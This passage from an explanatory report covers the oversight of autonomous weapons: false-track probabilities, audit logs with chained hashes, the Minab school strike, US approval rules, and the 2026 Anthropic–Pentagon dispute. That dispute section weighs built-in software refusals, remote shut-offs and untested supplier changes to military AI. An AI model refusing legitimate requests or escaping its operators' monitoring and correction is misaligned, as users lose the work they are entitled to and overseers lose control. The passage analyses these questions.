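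The Wall Street Journal gave the most detailed account, reporting that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had shot down all three jets. Zougla's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ* notes that this account rested on three unnamed sources and that Reuters couldn't verify it. 19FortyFive's *The End of 104-0* mentions other reports that blame surface-to-air missiles. Aktuálně.cz's *Drahý omyl nad Kuvajtem. Tři americké F-15 sestřelil jediný pilot spojenecké stíhačky*, which relays the Journal's story, says investigators were checking whether the jets' IFF worked, whether the Kuwaitis knew the jets' planned routes, and whether the two sides could talk to each other. Jamming and the number of radar signals may also have disrupted communications. If so, enemy action contributed to the mistake, even though nobody had forged a track. If the Journal is right, a person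 in a cockpit made the error, so the case is weak evidence about automated batteries.

About 21 hours earlier, an Iranian drone had hit an American command post at a Kuwaiti port and killed six soldiers. A heavily redacted Army review found that radar never detected the drone, according to an Associated Press story in The Straits Times, *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). Loudspeakers had announced an "all clear" about 20 minutes before it struck.

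A missed attack like this can make the next wrong attack more likely, because it changes what crews expect. Suppose that a crew comes to believe that one track in five is hostile when the true figure is still one in 100. A single sensor that favours "hostile" by 50 to 1 then seems to give

$$\frac{1}{4} \times 50 = 12.5, \quad \text{or a probability of } 93\%,$$

which is above the threshold for firing. The correct figure is still 34%. The crew may be right to raise its estimate after an attack, but it needs a reason for the new number, and commanders should lower it again when the raid is over.

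### Can a security claim carry a probability?

An assurance case might claim that the chance of a false track leading to an attack is below one in 100,000. This claim is open to a serious objection when it covers deception, because a probability describes how often something happens when circumstances vary by chance, whereas an enemy chooses them deliberately. A weakness may cause no wrong attacks for ten years and then, once the enemy finds it, cause one every time the enemy exploits it.

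A probability of deception can express a degree of belief. A commander deciding whether to switch the battery to automatic has to consider how likely deception seems, even if nobody writes down a number, and a written estimate is easier to criticise than an unspoken one. But the estimate is a judgement about the enemy, and the case shouldn't present it as a test result.

Some probabilities in security do have a firm basis, because the chance comes from nature, as with radar noise, or from the defender, as with a properly generated secret key. The enemy chooses neither. If each report carries a 64-bit authentication code, a forger without the key has about one chance in 18 billion billion of guessing the code on each attempt, regardless of skill.

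The case can therefore state what it assumes the enemy can do, and give a probability only within that assumption. Let $A$ mean that the enemy stays within the stated capabilities. Then

$$P(\text{wrong attack}) \le P(\text{wrong attack} \mid A) + P(\text{not } A).$$

If tests and analysis support a figure of one in 100,000 for the first term, but intelligence officers think there is a 5% chance that the enemy can do more than the case assumes, the overall bound is about 5%. More testing would hardly change it. The two figures should appear separately, since different people have to defend them.

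| What the enemy can do | What still protects the battery | Can tests support a number? |
|---|---|---|
| Jam, but not imitate anything | The camera and flight plans, provided silence doesn't count as hostile | Yes, from measured error rates |
| Deceive the radar but not the camera | The need for a matching image | Yes, from the camera's error rate |
| Deceive the radar and camera together | Confirmation from outside the battery, and the cap of four launches | No |
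| Sign reports with a stolen key | The battery's own sensors, and new keys once somebody notices the theft | Only for the sensors |

Engineers may list only the capabilities that their defences can handle. The army can reduce this risk by having intelligence staff write the list before the engineers see it. The staff should also assume that the enemy knows how the battery works, because equipment gets captured and manuals leak. The cap of four launches does not depend on the list, because it applies even to a deception that nobody foresaw.

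The claim is then valid only while the list remains accurate. A review should follow if a transponder is captured, the enemy fields a new aircraft, or a test team gets a false track past both sensors. A review should also be scheduled for a fixed date, since the enemy may improve without anyone noticing. Until the review is finished, the battery should again require an operator's approval for each attack, and the operator should have at least one source of evidence that the suspected deception can't affect.

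## Records and audit

An audit record is a protected log that lets people who weren't there establish what happened. If the example battery shoots down an airliner at 14:12, investigators can use the log to find out who had given the battery permission to attack and within what limits, what the sensors reported, what the operator saw, and which version of the software was running. They can also find out who approved the shot, whether anyone sent a stop order, and whether the battery received it.

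Memory is a poor substitute for records. Without the recorded data from the USS Vincennes, the Navy's inquiry would have had to rely much more on the crew's mistaken reports that the airliner was descending.

### The minimum record

| Question | What the battery has to record |
|---|---|
| Who held authority? | The signed grant, the chain of delegation behind it, and the time the battery accepted it |
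| Within what limits? | Area, period, target class, launch cap and evidence rule, with every change and every check against them |
| What did the system detect? | Radar detections, camera images, radio queries and replies, and the health of each sensor |
| What did it take from elsewhere? | Flight plans and reports from other units, with their origin and date |
| What did the operator see? | A recording of the screen, and of voices in the cabin and on the radio |
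| Which software ran? | A fingerprint of every program, classifier and settings file |
| Who approved? | The operator's identity, the time, and the track's position and history at that moment; in automatic mode, who switched it on |
| Did anyone order a stop? | When someone sent the order, and when the battery received it, displayed it and acted on it |
| What happened? | Release consent, fire commands, the missile's reports and the crew's assessment |

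Investigators can use the four times recorded for a stop order to distinguish faults that otherwise look alike. If the order left headquarters but never arrived, the radio link failed. If it arrived but the screen didn't display it, the software failed. If the screen displayed it for five seconds before the launch, investigators need to interview the operator.

The battery also has to record what didn't work, including unsent messages and refused shots. A log of failed calls might have settled whether the operator who shot down flight 752 tried to reach his coordination centre.

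The voice recording is a better guide to what the operator understood than the screen recording, particularly if investigators also interview the crew before its members compare accounts.

Storage is cheap enough to keep most of these records. Recording the camera image and the screen at 5 megabits per second each takes about 108 gigabytes a day. Raw radar echoes take up far more space, so the battery could keep only those from the few minutes around each launch or refusal.

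### Clocks

Suppose headquarters logs a stop order at 14:12:03.0 and the battery logs a launch at 14:12:03.4. These records establish that the order went out before the launch if the two clocks agree to within a tenth of a second, but not if they could differ by a full second.

An ordinary quartz clock may drift by 20 parts in a million, or about 1.7 seconds a day. Correcting it against the headquarters clock every hour keeps the error to about 0.07 seconds. The missile battery should log the size of each correction, because a sudden jump may mean that somebody has tampered with the clock. The accuracy needed depends on the dispute. An accuracy of 3 seconds, as in Iran's timeline for flight 752, is enough to put events 20 seconds apart in sequence, but not to show whether a stop order arrived before a launch that happened at almost the same moment.

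### Chained fingerprints

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. Changing one character of the data changes the whole fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct different data with the same one. In a chained log, each fingerprint covers both the new entry and the previous fingerprint. If $r_n$ is entry number $n$ and $H$ is the hash function, then

$$h_n = H(r_n, h_{n-1}).$$

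Suppose somebody changes entry 50 of 200 from "track 14: unknown" to "track 14: hostile". The entry's fingerprint changes and no longer fits the chain. To hide the change, the forger has to recompute every fingerprint from 50 to 200, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. A chain by itself is therefore weak protection against anyone who controls the whole log.

This protection becomes strong once another party holds a later fingerprint. If headquarters received fingerprint 180 at 14:15, nobody can alter any of the first 180 entries without creating a mismatch. A typical fingerprint is 32 bytes long, so sending one every 10 seconds needs only about 26 bits per second, which even a poor radio link can usually carry. Entries made after the link fails stay unprotected until it returns.

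The chain can't reveal an event that the battery never logged. A routine entry every second helps because it makes gaps obvious. The chain also preserves errors, such as a wrong label from the camera, that an investigator needs to see.

### Copies and capture

Neither the crew nor the commander who issued the grant should hold the only copy of the records, since either may have something to hide. A day's video would take 100 days to send over a link that carries 100 kilobits per second, but a thousand written entries of 500 bytes each would take 40 seconds. The battery can therefore send the entries immediately, along with a fingerprint of each video file, and somebody can carry the video on a drive at the end of the watch.

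An enemy who captures the log could learn the battery's evidence rule and how far its radar reaches. Public-key encryption prevents this by letting the battery write entries that only headquarters can read. But the crew then can't review its own shots, so a force might leave the last hour of entries readable.

A captor could also take the battery's signing key and forge old entries. In the late 1990s, the American cryptographers Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey described a log that prevents such forgery. After each entry, the machine computes a new key from the old one and erases the old one. Nobody can run the computation backwards, so a captor who gets the current key can't forge earlier entries.

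If the recorder breaks, the battery should lose its automatic mode but still be able to fire when an operator approves. Disabling the battery completely would let an enemy disarm it by attacking the recorder, while keeping automatic mode on would let the software choose targets with nobody able to check its choices afterwards.

### Munitions that destroy their own records

When a loitering munition destroys its target, it also destroys its own log, including the last camera images, the classifier's labels for them, and any sign that the munition switched from one vehicle to another in the final seconds.

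Much of the record can be kept outside the munition. Before launch, the crew can store the grant of engagement authority, the target description, the name of the person who launched the munition and an exact copy of its software. In flight, the munition can transmit its position and what it is tracking. The image of the chosen target is the most valuable item, but the time available to send it limits its size. Over a 100-kilobit-per-second link, a 50-kilobyte image takes 4 seconds to send, during which a munition flying at 30 m/s covers 120 m. A rough 5-kilobyte version takes 0.4 seconds, or 12 m of flight.

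Jamming can block all these reports, and is also a main reason for letting munitions choose their own targets. The attacks with the least human involvement therefore tend to leave the thinnest records. A second drone can film the strike, but the footage won't show why the software selected the target. An armoured memory chip might survive the explosion, but the enemy is more likely to reach it first, as the readable code in the wreckage of a Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia illustrates. A commander who sends out a munition that can't report should at least limit it to a smaller area and a shorter period, because nobody will be able to detect and correct a pattern of mistakes.

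### Three kinds of audit

An audit before fielding, done alongside the tests that support the assurance case, checks whether the record would be good enough to reconstruct an engagement. The simplest way is to stage an engagement, give the log to people who weren't present, and ask them to work out what happened. If they can't tell who approved the shot, the battery isn't ready to be fielded. Such checks are much cheaper early in a project. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports that the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that Pentagon-wide test policies weren't fully consistent with leading practices such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly.

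During service, auditors look for habits that will eventually cause an accident. If a proper check takes 20 seconds and an operator approves most tracks within two seconds, the operator probably isn't checking. Auditors can review a random sample of approvals. If 1% of approvals are faulty, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. Regular audits also catch faults that crews have got used to, like the identification and data-link problems that went on for weeks aboard the Gettysburg.

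After an incident, investigators first preserve the evidence. They copy the log, seal the original and keep the exact software version, which an update might otherwise overwrite. They can then replay the recorded inputs through that version. If the system mistook an airliner for a bomber, for example, and does so again in the replay, they can change one input at a time, perhaps restoring a missing flight plan, until the label changes. If the replay doesn't repeat the mistake, the record is incomplete or the error depended on something the replay didn't reproduce, such as timing.

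### The GAO report of October 2026

Auditing weapons in service takes staff, and the Pentagon has few people working on responsible AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a report to Congress dated 14 October 2026, examines how the department has carried out its 2022 plan for the responsible use of AI. The plan has 64 "lines of effort". The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer provides guidance, and the armed services and defence agencies do much of the work.

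According to Military Times, GAO found that 29 of the 64 efforts were still incomplete in April 2026. The responsible-AI division in the chief officer's organisation had filled only 3 of its 10 authorised posts as of February. A council meant to help the services solve shared problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

GAO also surveyed officials about ten AI projects, including some for automatic target recognition. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story, reports that three of the ten officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Four said their project's requirements didn't align with the department's responsible-AI principles.

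The survey is too small to estimate a rate for the whole department, which had reported 378 uses of AI by February. Even if GAO had picked the ten projects at random, a result of three out of ten would be compatible with a department-wide rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Some of the projects were also at an early stage, when "don't know" may only mean that nobody has planned that far ahead. The principles come from a memo, which the official who directed the review said was not a department instruction, whereas autonomous weapons also come under the binding directive. The staffing figures are stronger evidence of a problem, because a division with three people can't offer much help to hundreds of projects.

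The Pentagon agreed with GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing needs. But its officials had told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring, and KJZZ reports that the department had made neither change by 22 October. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* adds that GAO asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to act on older recommendations, including one to specify which organisations handle which AI duties. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had given priority to speed in January, when he said moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment".

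### The responsibility gap

Some critics of autonomous weapons think that even a perfect record would leave nobody to hold responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem the "responsibility gap" in 2004, writing about machines that learn, and Robert Sparrow built a case against autonomous weapons on a similar idea in 2007. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A force may use a weapon only if somebody can justly answer for the deaths it causes.
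2. People can justly answer for an outcome only if they controlled it and could have foreseen it.
3. An autonomous weapon will sometimes attack a target that its programmers, commander and operator neither chose nor could have foreseen.
4. The weapon can't answer for the attack, because blame and punishment mean nothing to it.
5. So nobody can justly answer for some of the deaths.
6. So no force may use autonomous weapons.

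The usual reply is that command responsibility already covers these deaths. According to a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, American targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, makes commanders responsible for "priorities, effects, and timing" and for following the law of war, whatever automated tools they use. On this view, the commander who switched on the battery is responsible for what it does.

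"Command responsibility" has a narrower meaning in international criminal law, where it makes commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. A battery can't commit a crime because it has no intentions, so the doctrine doesn't strictly apply when the battery itself makes a mistake. The commander's responsibility then has to rest on their own decision to use the weapon at that place and time.

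That is a sound basis, because the second premise requires too much foresight. A commander only needs to foresee that the battery may misidentify airliners, not that it will misidentify a particular one at 14:12. Blycha and colleagues make this point about civil liability for AI agents, which depends on whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not on exactly how it came about. Criminal liability is harder to establish because war crimes mostly require intent or knowledge, so a commander who was merely careless may face military discipline at most.

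Even if engineers test the battery well and the commander sets sensible limits, a rare combination of events can still kill people. Blaming the commander would then be unfair. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in that position a "moral crumple zone", who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. But artillery shells also fall short because of defects that no inspection could find, and few people conclude that artillery is forbidden. The first premise rules out most weapons if it requires a guilty person for every death, but a named commander can meet it if it requires only that somebody answer for the decision to use the weapon.

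The remaining problem is largely one of evidence, because many people contribute to each engagement and each can plausibly blame someone else. Records can settle some of these disputes. If a commander already knew from an audit that operators refused three shots at airliners last month, the commander can't claim that the fourth was unforeseeable. Blycha and colleagues want their interlock to keep governance records partly for this purpose. If everyone took proper care, however, records won't show that anyone was at fault, and the state may still owe the victims' families an explanation and compensation.

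### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) puts the dead at more than 150, including at least 123 children. A Tomahawk is a cruise missile that normally flies to an aim point people have chosen beforehand, so this wasn't an autonomous weapon picking the wrong target. The strike shows that an audit may have to go back to how people chose the aim point before launch.

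The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites Bloomberg's report that satellite images showed walls separating the two by about 2017, and a football field and bright paint a year later. In 2019, an American analyst noted changes at the site in a system separate from the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. People reviewed the building again in later years but didn't correct the database, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*.

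Anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation also said that people had relied too much on AI. They said some staff at US Central Command had expected the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and preparing targets, to notice outdated or conflicting information. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Zee News also says there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or decided to attack the school. By late September the Pentagon had released no report, so there was no published official finding that AI caused the strike. A spokesperson said the incident was still under investigation.

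An outsider would need different records to test each explanation:

| Possible explanation | Records that would support or refute it |
|---|---|
| The main database was wrong and the planners didn't know | Every version of the site's entry, who reviewed it and when, and who had opened the 2019 note |
| Staff skipped a check because they trusted Maven | The list of required checks, with names and times, and the instructions on what Maven could detect |
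| Maven held newer evidence but didn't display it | Its inputs for this site, its software version and what it displayed to each user |
| There were too few people or too little time | The time spent on each target, and which targets went to civilian-harm specialists |
| The missiles missed their aim point | The approved coordinates and those loaded into the missiles |

Several explanations could be true at once. The officials said that no civilian-harm specialist had reviewed the site and that there was less time for checks because of the order for a massive assault, which hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours. A log that began when the crew received its orders would have contained none of the errors from 2019. The example battery has the same weakness if somebody loads last week's flight plans, so its record needs to include the origin and date of any data it takes from elsewhere.

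Outsiders have established a good deal without such records. Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, and commercial satellite images showed the changes to the school. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime because it was indiscriminate. A White House spokeswoman dismissed the UN Human Rights Council as having "accomplished nothing for human rights". Investigators can use evidence from the ground to establish what hit the school and whom it killed, but they need internal records to explain why the school was still on the list.

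### Secrecy and independent review

Armed forces have good reasons to keep some of these records secret. If an enemy learned that the example battery attacks only aircraft flying faster than 200 m/s, its bombers would slow to 190 m/s. Intelligence records can also expose the people and satellites that supplied them.

But secrecy also protects whoever made the mistake, and the institution under review usually decides what to release. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military delayed an intelligence review connected to the Minab strike. The targeting doctrine that holds commanders responsible is unclassified, but NDTV reports that the latest version available to the public is from 2018. Congress receives notice when the Pentagon waives its senior review of an autonomous weapon, but that notice does little to explain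 why a particular attack went wrong.

Security clearances help reviewers only if they can also get the documents. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of DoD Processes and Procedures for Addressing Information Requests* (2025) recommended that the Pentagon agree on procedures with GAO for requests involving highly sensitive information. Outside the military, DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* that a lack of cooperation from agencies kept GAO from establishing how much access the government-efficiency team known as DOGE had gained to computer systems at six agencies. Two agencies disputed GAO's authority to investigate at all.

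Chained fingerprints partly solve this problem. Every day, the army could lodge the battery's latest fingerprint with a court or a parliamentary committee, without revealing the log's contents. If an incident led to an inquiry two years later, cleared investigators could compare the log they received with the fingerprint lodged on the day of the incident and detect any later changes. The army could still refuse to hand over the log.

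## National approval rules

An assurance case protects people only if someone with the power to refuse approval reads it. For American autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 determines who that is. The Pentagon issued it in November 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. It doesn't ban any class of weapon or require a human in the loop. The example battery may therefore fire by itself if senior officials have approved it or it falls under an exemption.

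### Two senior reviews

An autonomous weapon with no exemption needs approval before formal development and again before fielding. The Department of Defense requires three senior officials to agree each time:

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | The Under Secretaries for Policy and for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The Under Secretaries for Policy and for Acquisition and Sustainment, and the Vice Chairman |
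| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Demonstrations of the weapon, its procedures and its training confirm it |
| Risk to others | The design and the plan for using the weapon take account of people and objects that aren't targets | Somebody is watching for changes in surroundings, data or use that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist | Testers have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
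| Law | Lawyers have done a preliminary review | Lawyers have done a further review |

The first review comes fairly late. In a major programme, formal development begins at "Milestone B", the decision to start full engineering work, so a laboratory can build and test an early prototype before any senior official has to approve it. The second approval is required before fielding, which means putting a weapon, even a prototype, into operational use. An army would need this approval to send ten experimental drones to a war, but not to fly them in an exercise.

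An approved weapon has to go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers it. Retraining the battery's camera to recognise a repainted bomber probably wouldn't require new reviews, but adapting the battery to attack tanks would. Many changes will be harder to classify, and a working group of policy, engineering, testing and legal staff can advise on them.

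### Exemptions and waivers

The exemptions depend on how the military intends to use a weapon:

| Version of the example battery | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| An operator selects every target, and the battery has no autonomous mode | No |
| It fires by itself under supervision, defending a staffed base against a sudden or massed attack | No |
| It does the same to protect drones deployed on an operation | No |
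| It jams enemy drones by itself and harms nobody | No |
| It fires by itself with nobody supervising | Yes |
| It fires by itself under supervision, but to hunt bombers over enemy territory | Yes |

The exemptions for supervised defence cover only attacks on "materiel", meaning equipment. The military counts aircraft as equipment, so an attack on a crewed bomber is exempt even though the people in it would die. A supervised gun that targeted individual soldiers would need senior review.

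Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review. The Department of Defense also wants officials to record why each weapon is exempt, and it forbids commanders to use one outside its exemption without specific approval. A crew that left an exempt battery unsupervised in automatic mode would break this rule. The directive doesn't cover mines, cyber weapons, or software that isn't part of a weapon system, so a program that only draws up lists of targets needs no senior review, even if the people who fire the weapons rely on it heavily.

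In cases of urgent military need, the Vice Chairman or any of the three under secretaries can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior reviews. The directive doesn't define "urgent" or set a time limit on waivers. A waiver removes only the senior reviews, because the duties to test a weapon and check its legality appear in other parts of the directive.

The defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of these waivers. The fiscal 2024 act requires notice within 30 days of any change to the directive itself. The defence committees should therefore learn of a waiver or a change even if the public doesn't.

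The directive allows fully autonomous offensive weapons after review, but its text doesn't show whether any has passed. Just Security therefore went too far in July 2026 when it argued that, on a natural reading of the directive, the US military doesn't currently authorise any such weapon. Its observations that no public report describes such a deployment and that the Pentagon hasn't directly ruled one out are better supported. It also said that Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis, could eventually need this kind of approval.

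### The update ordered in June 2026

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline passed by the end of September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December, so the 2023 version is the latest public text.

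The Pentagon may have finished an update without releasing it. The memorandum doesn't require publication, and it separately orders a classified annex on sensitive matters. The update may instead be late.

The memorandum gives few clues about what the new text should contain. Its criticism that earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy" suggests a lighter process. But it requires military AI to be controllable, and defines this as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action. A drone that can't communicate after launch meets that definition poorly. If the update applied the definition strictly to individual weapons, the rules for such drones could become tighter.

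Just Security wanted the update to cover AI agents that plan strikes and propose courses of action to commanders. This is a sensible request, because the current rules concentrate on the weapon, while more of the important choices may soon be made in software that feeds many weapons at once. The strike on the school in Minab, for example, began with a database error that even a perfect review of the Tomahawk missile would not have found.

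### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

The Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets in April without announcing it. The new version isn't public, so outsiders know about it from Bloomberg's account, which NDTV published as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future predicts a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

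The same doctrine warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but, according to Bloomberg, doesn't supply them.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. That may well be current practice, but the directive doesn't require it, so the Pentagon could change the practice without changing the text. The doctrine shows what military planners expect to need, but it doesn't authorise any weapon, and the senior reviews would still apply when somebody proposed to build one.

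### Faster approval for counter-drone weapons

A 28 September memorandum by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth changes how weapons that shoot down or jam drones are approved. Many of these weapons are exempt from senior review because they defend staffed bases and operate under supervision. Ordinary safety, legal and cybersecurity reviews, which Hegseth wants to speed up, are the main check on the exempt weapons.

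Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reports that officials must treat any delay in handling a counter-drone request as an operational risk. A joint task force, JIATF-401, will keep a shared store of technical data, hazard assessments and approved safety measures. The department's own summary, reposted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, gives more detail:

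- An armed service won't repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.
- Officials can give interim or time-limited approval if tests indicate that the risk is low or manageable.
- Legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days once the lawyers have the information they need.
- If nobody acts on a request within 30 days, the requester notifies Hegseth's office.
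- Anyone who refuses a request has to write down the reason and send it to the task force.

Sharing reviews is a good idea when the evidence transfers. If the army has shown that a launcher can't fire without release consent, the navy learns little by testing the same circuit again. Evidence about identification is less likely to transfer. A gun that has operated safely at a desert base may be dangerous beside a busy airport, and somebody has to decide whether the airport is a "material change" or part of the same use.

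The rule on refusals also puts uneven pressure on reviewers. An official who refuses approval must explain the decision to a task force whose job is to get these weapons into service, and the department's summary mentions no similar report for approvals. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that officials must also record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The reported changes in the corrected copy, dated 5 November, concern only which lawyers handle the reviews. The department says that the policy authorises no compromise on public safety, but that assurance will depend on how reviewers act when a deadline is close and the test results are unclear.

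### A new command for autonomous warfare

Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. A four-star officer will lead the command, which will build autonomous and robotic equipment and provide it to the rest of the military, according to *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times.

The Autonomous Warfare Command doesn't fully exist yet. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo that sets 1 October 2027 as the date for a first working version. The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. A new unified combatant command needs authority from Congress, but the two people who run the project wrote in the memo that Hegseth could delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't pass legislation.

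The published plans do not move the senior reviews to the new command. Its approved mission is to field cheap uncrewed weapons quickly and in large numbers, so its commander would be a poor choice to judge whether those weapons are safe enough. The independence of the three officials who sign the reviews will matter more if a four-star officer is pressing them for an answer.

### The defence bills for fiscal 2027

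The Pentagon can rewrite a directive on its own. A bill from the Senate Armed Services Committee would put much of this one into law, which only Congress could then change. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the provisions. The bill would make the existing review process compulsory and keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it would add specific requirements:

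- Human operators can supervise the system, and they can intervene or end its operation.
- Fail-safe mechanisms allow manual control.
- The system keeps records of the data and logic it used to select targets.
- The Pentagon keeps a central store of reports on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The bill would also forbid using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not for choosing nuclear targets.

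If these requirements apply to every autonomous weapon at every moment, they go much further than the directive. A loitering munition under heavy jamming can't accept supervision or return to manual control. The bill may not be intended to outlaw such munitions, since the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. A final text would need to specify whether an operator must be able to intervene throughout an attack or only while a link exists.

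The Pentagon's operational test office would have to check that these weapons work against adaptive enemies, but the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. If Congress requires a more demanding review by law, it won't get one unless the testers are funded.

The House bill differs somewhat from the Senate bill on buying weapons in general. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, finds the House bill friendlier to industry, with provisions to speed up commercial purchasing reforms, while the Senate bill would require more reports and restrict officials' travel until they meet set objectives. The bills also differ over a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command. The Senate version would authorise one similar to the command Hegseth announced.

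Neither bill had become law by mid-November. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), dated 17 November, reports that the House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. The Senate committee had approved its own by 18 to 9, but a vote to begin debate failed on 14 July because it needed 60 votes in favour and received 50, with 46 against. Committee staff were negotiating a compromise. In Defense Daily's *Kaine*, Senator Tim Kaine predicted that Congress would settle the policy bill and the defence spending bill at the same time.

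If no compromise passes by 3 January 2027, both bills expire. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Senator Jack Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee. The autonomous-weapons provisions largely follow a bill that he and Senator Chris Coons introduced, so they would have a good chance of returning if the current bills expire.

### Anthropic and the power to say no

Suppliers can also refuse to allow certain military uses of their products. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, supplied them to the Pentagon's classified networks but wouldn't allow their use in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. After the disagreement became public in February 2026, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which discourages or bars military contractors from using its products.

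Anthropic argued that current AI isn't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that a person should make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. It argued that the law and its own policies already limit what it may do, and that commanders who answer to elected leaders should decide how to fight, not a company.

Both arguments have a weak point. The Pentagon can rewrite the policies it offered as reassurance, and within months the White House ordered it to update the main one. But a company's executives can also change their minds about what their products may do, and voters can't remove them.

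The first court rulings differed. In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding them probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate version of the supply-chain label while it considered the case. Neither ruling decided whether a supplier may limit how an armed force uses its software. The California judge accepted that the Pentagon could stop using Claude and buy from another supplier, but objected to punishment beyond that.

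The government also told the court that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic replied that it had no means of doing so once the model was on the military's systems. This part of the dispute matters most for weapons, because a supplier can have several quite different kinds of power:

| What the supplier can do | Risk if it has this power | Risk if it doesn't |
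|---|---|---|
| Limit uses in the contract | The army goes without, or buys from a less careful company | The army uses a classifier for a job that its maker knows it can't do |
| Build refusals into the software | The software refuses a legitimate request in combat | The software carries out a request that somebody should have questioned |
| Shut the software off remotely | A thief with the supplier's key disarms every battery at once | A dangerous defect stays in use until the army acts |
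| Change the software without approval | Nobody has tested the version in use | Repairs arrive later |

NSPM-11 directs agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can prevent the use of, disable or degrade an AI system that the military depends on, or materially modify one without the government's knowledge and approval. This is right for remote shut-offs and untested changes. A hidden off switch lets someone outside the chain of command stop the system, and an enemy could use it by stealing a single key. Defects are dangerous too, but a contract can require the supplier to report them at once and let the army decide whether to stop using the system.

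Contract limits are different because the army knows about them before it buys and can plan around them. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* interprets the memorandum as preventing a company from withdrawing a deployed model, even over safety concerns. The memorandum also orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with exceptions of up to a year. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, take this to cover companies that repeatedly limit government use. The memorandum doesn't make clear whether a limit that both sides signed counts as the power to "prevent use".

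A buyer may reasonably refuse to accept a supplier's limits on how its software is used. But if the buyer drives away every supplier willing to state such limits, it loses useful information, because the maker often knows best where its software fails. An assurance team using the AMLAS method starts by stating where and when a classifier will work. A supplier that says "don't use this to choose targets without a person" has provided part of that statement, and a team that ignores it should have evidence that the supplier is wrong.

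### Rules in other countries

Most large military powers have promised to check the legality of new weapons. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires this of its parties, which include the United Kingdom, China, Russia and Ukraine. The United States and Israel haven't joined the protocol, although the United States conducts legal reviews under its own policy. Few governments publish the results.

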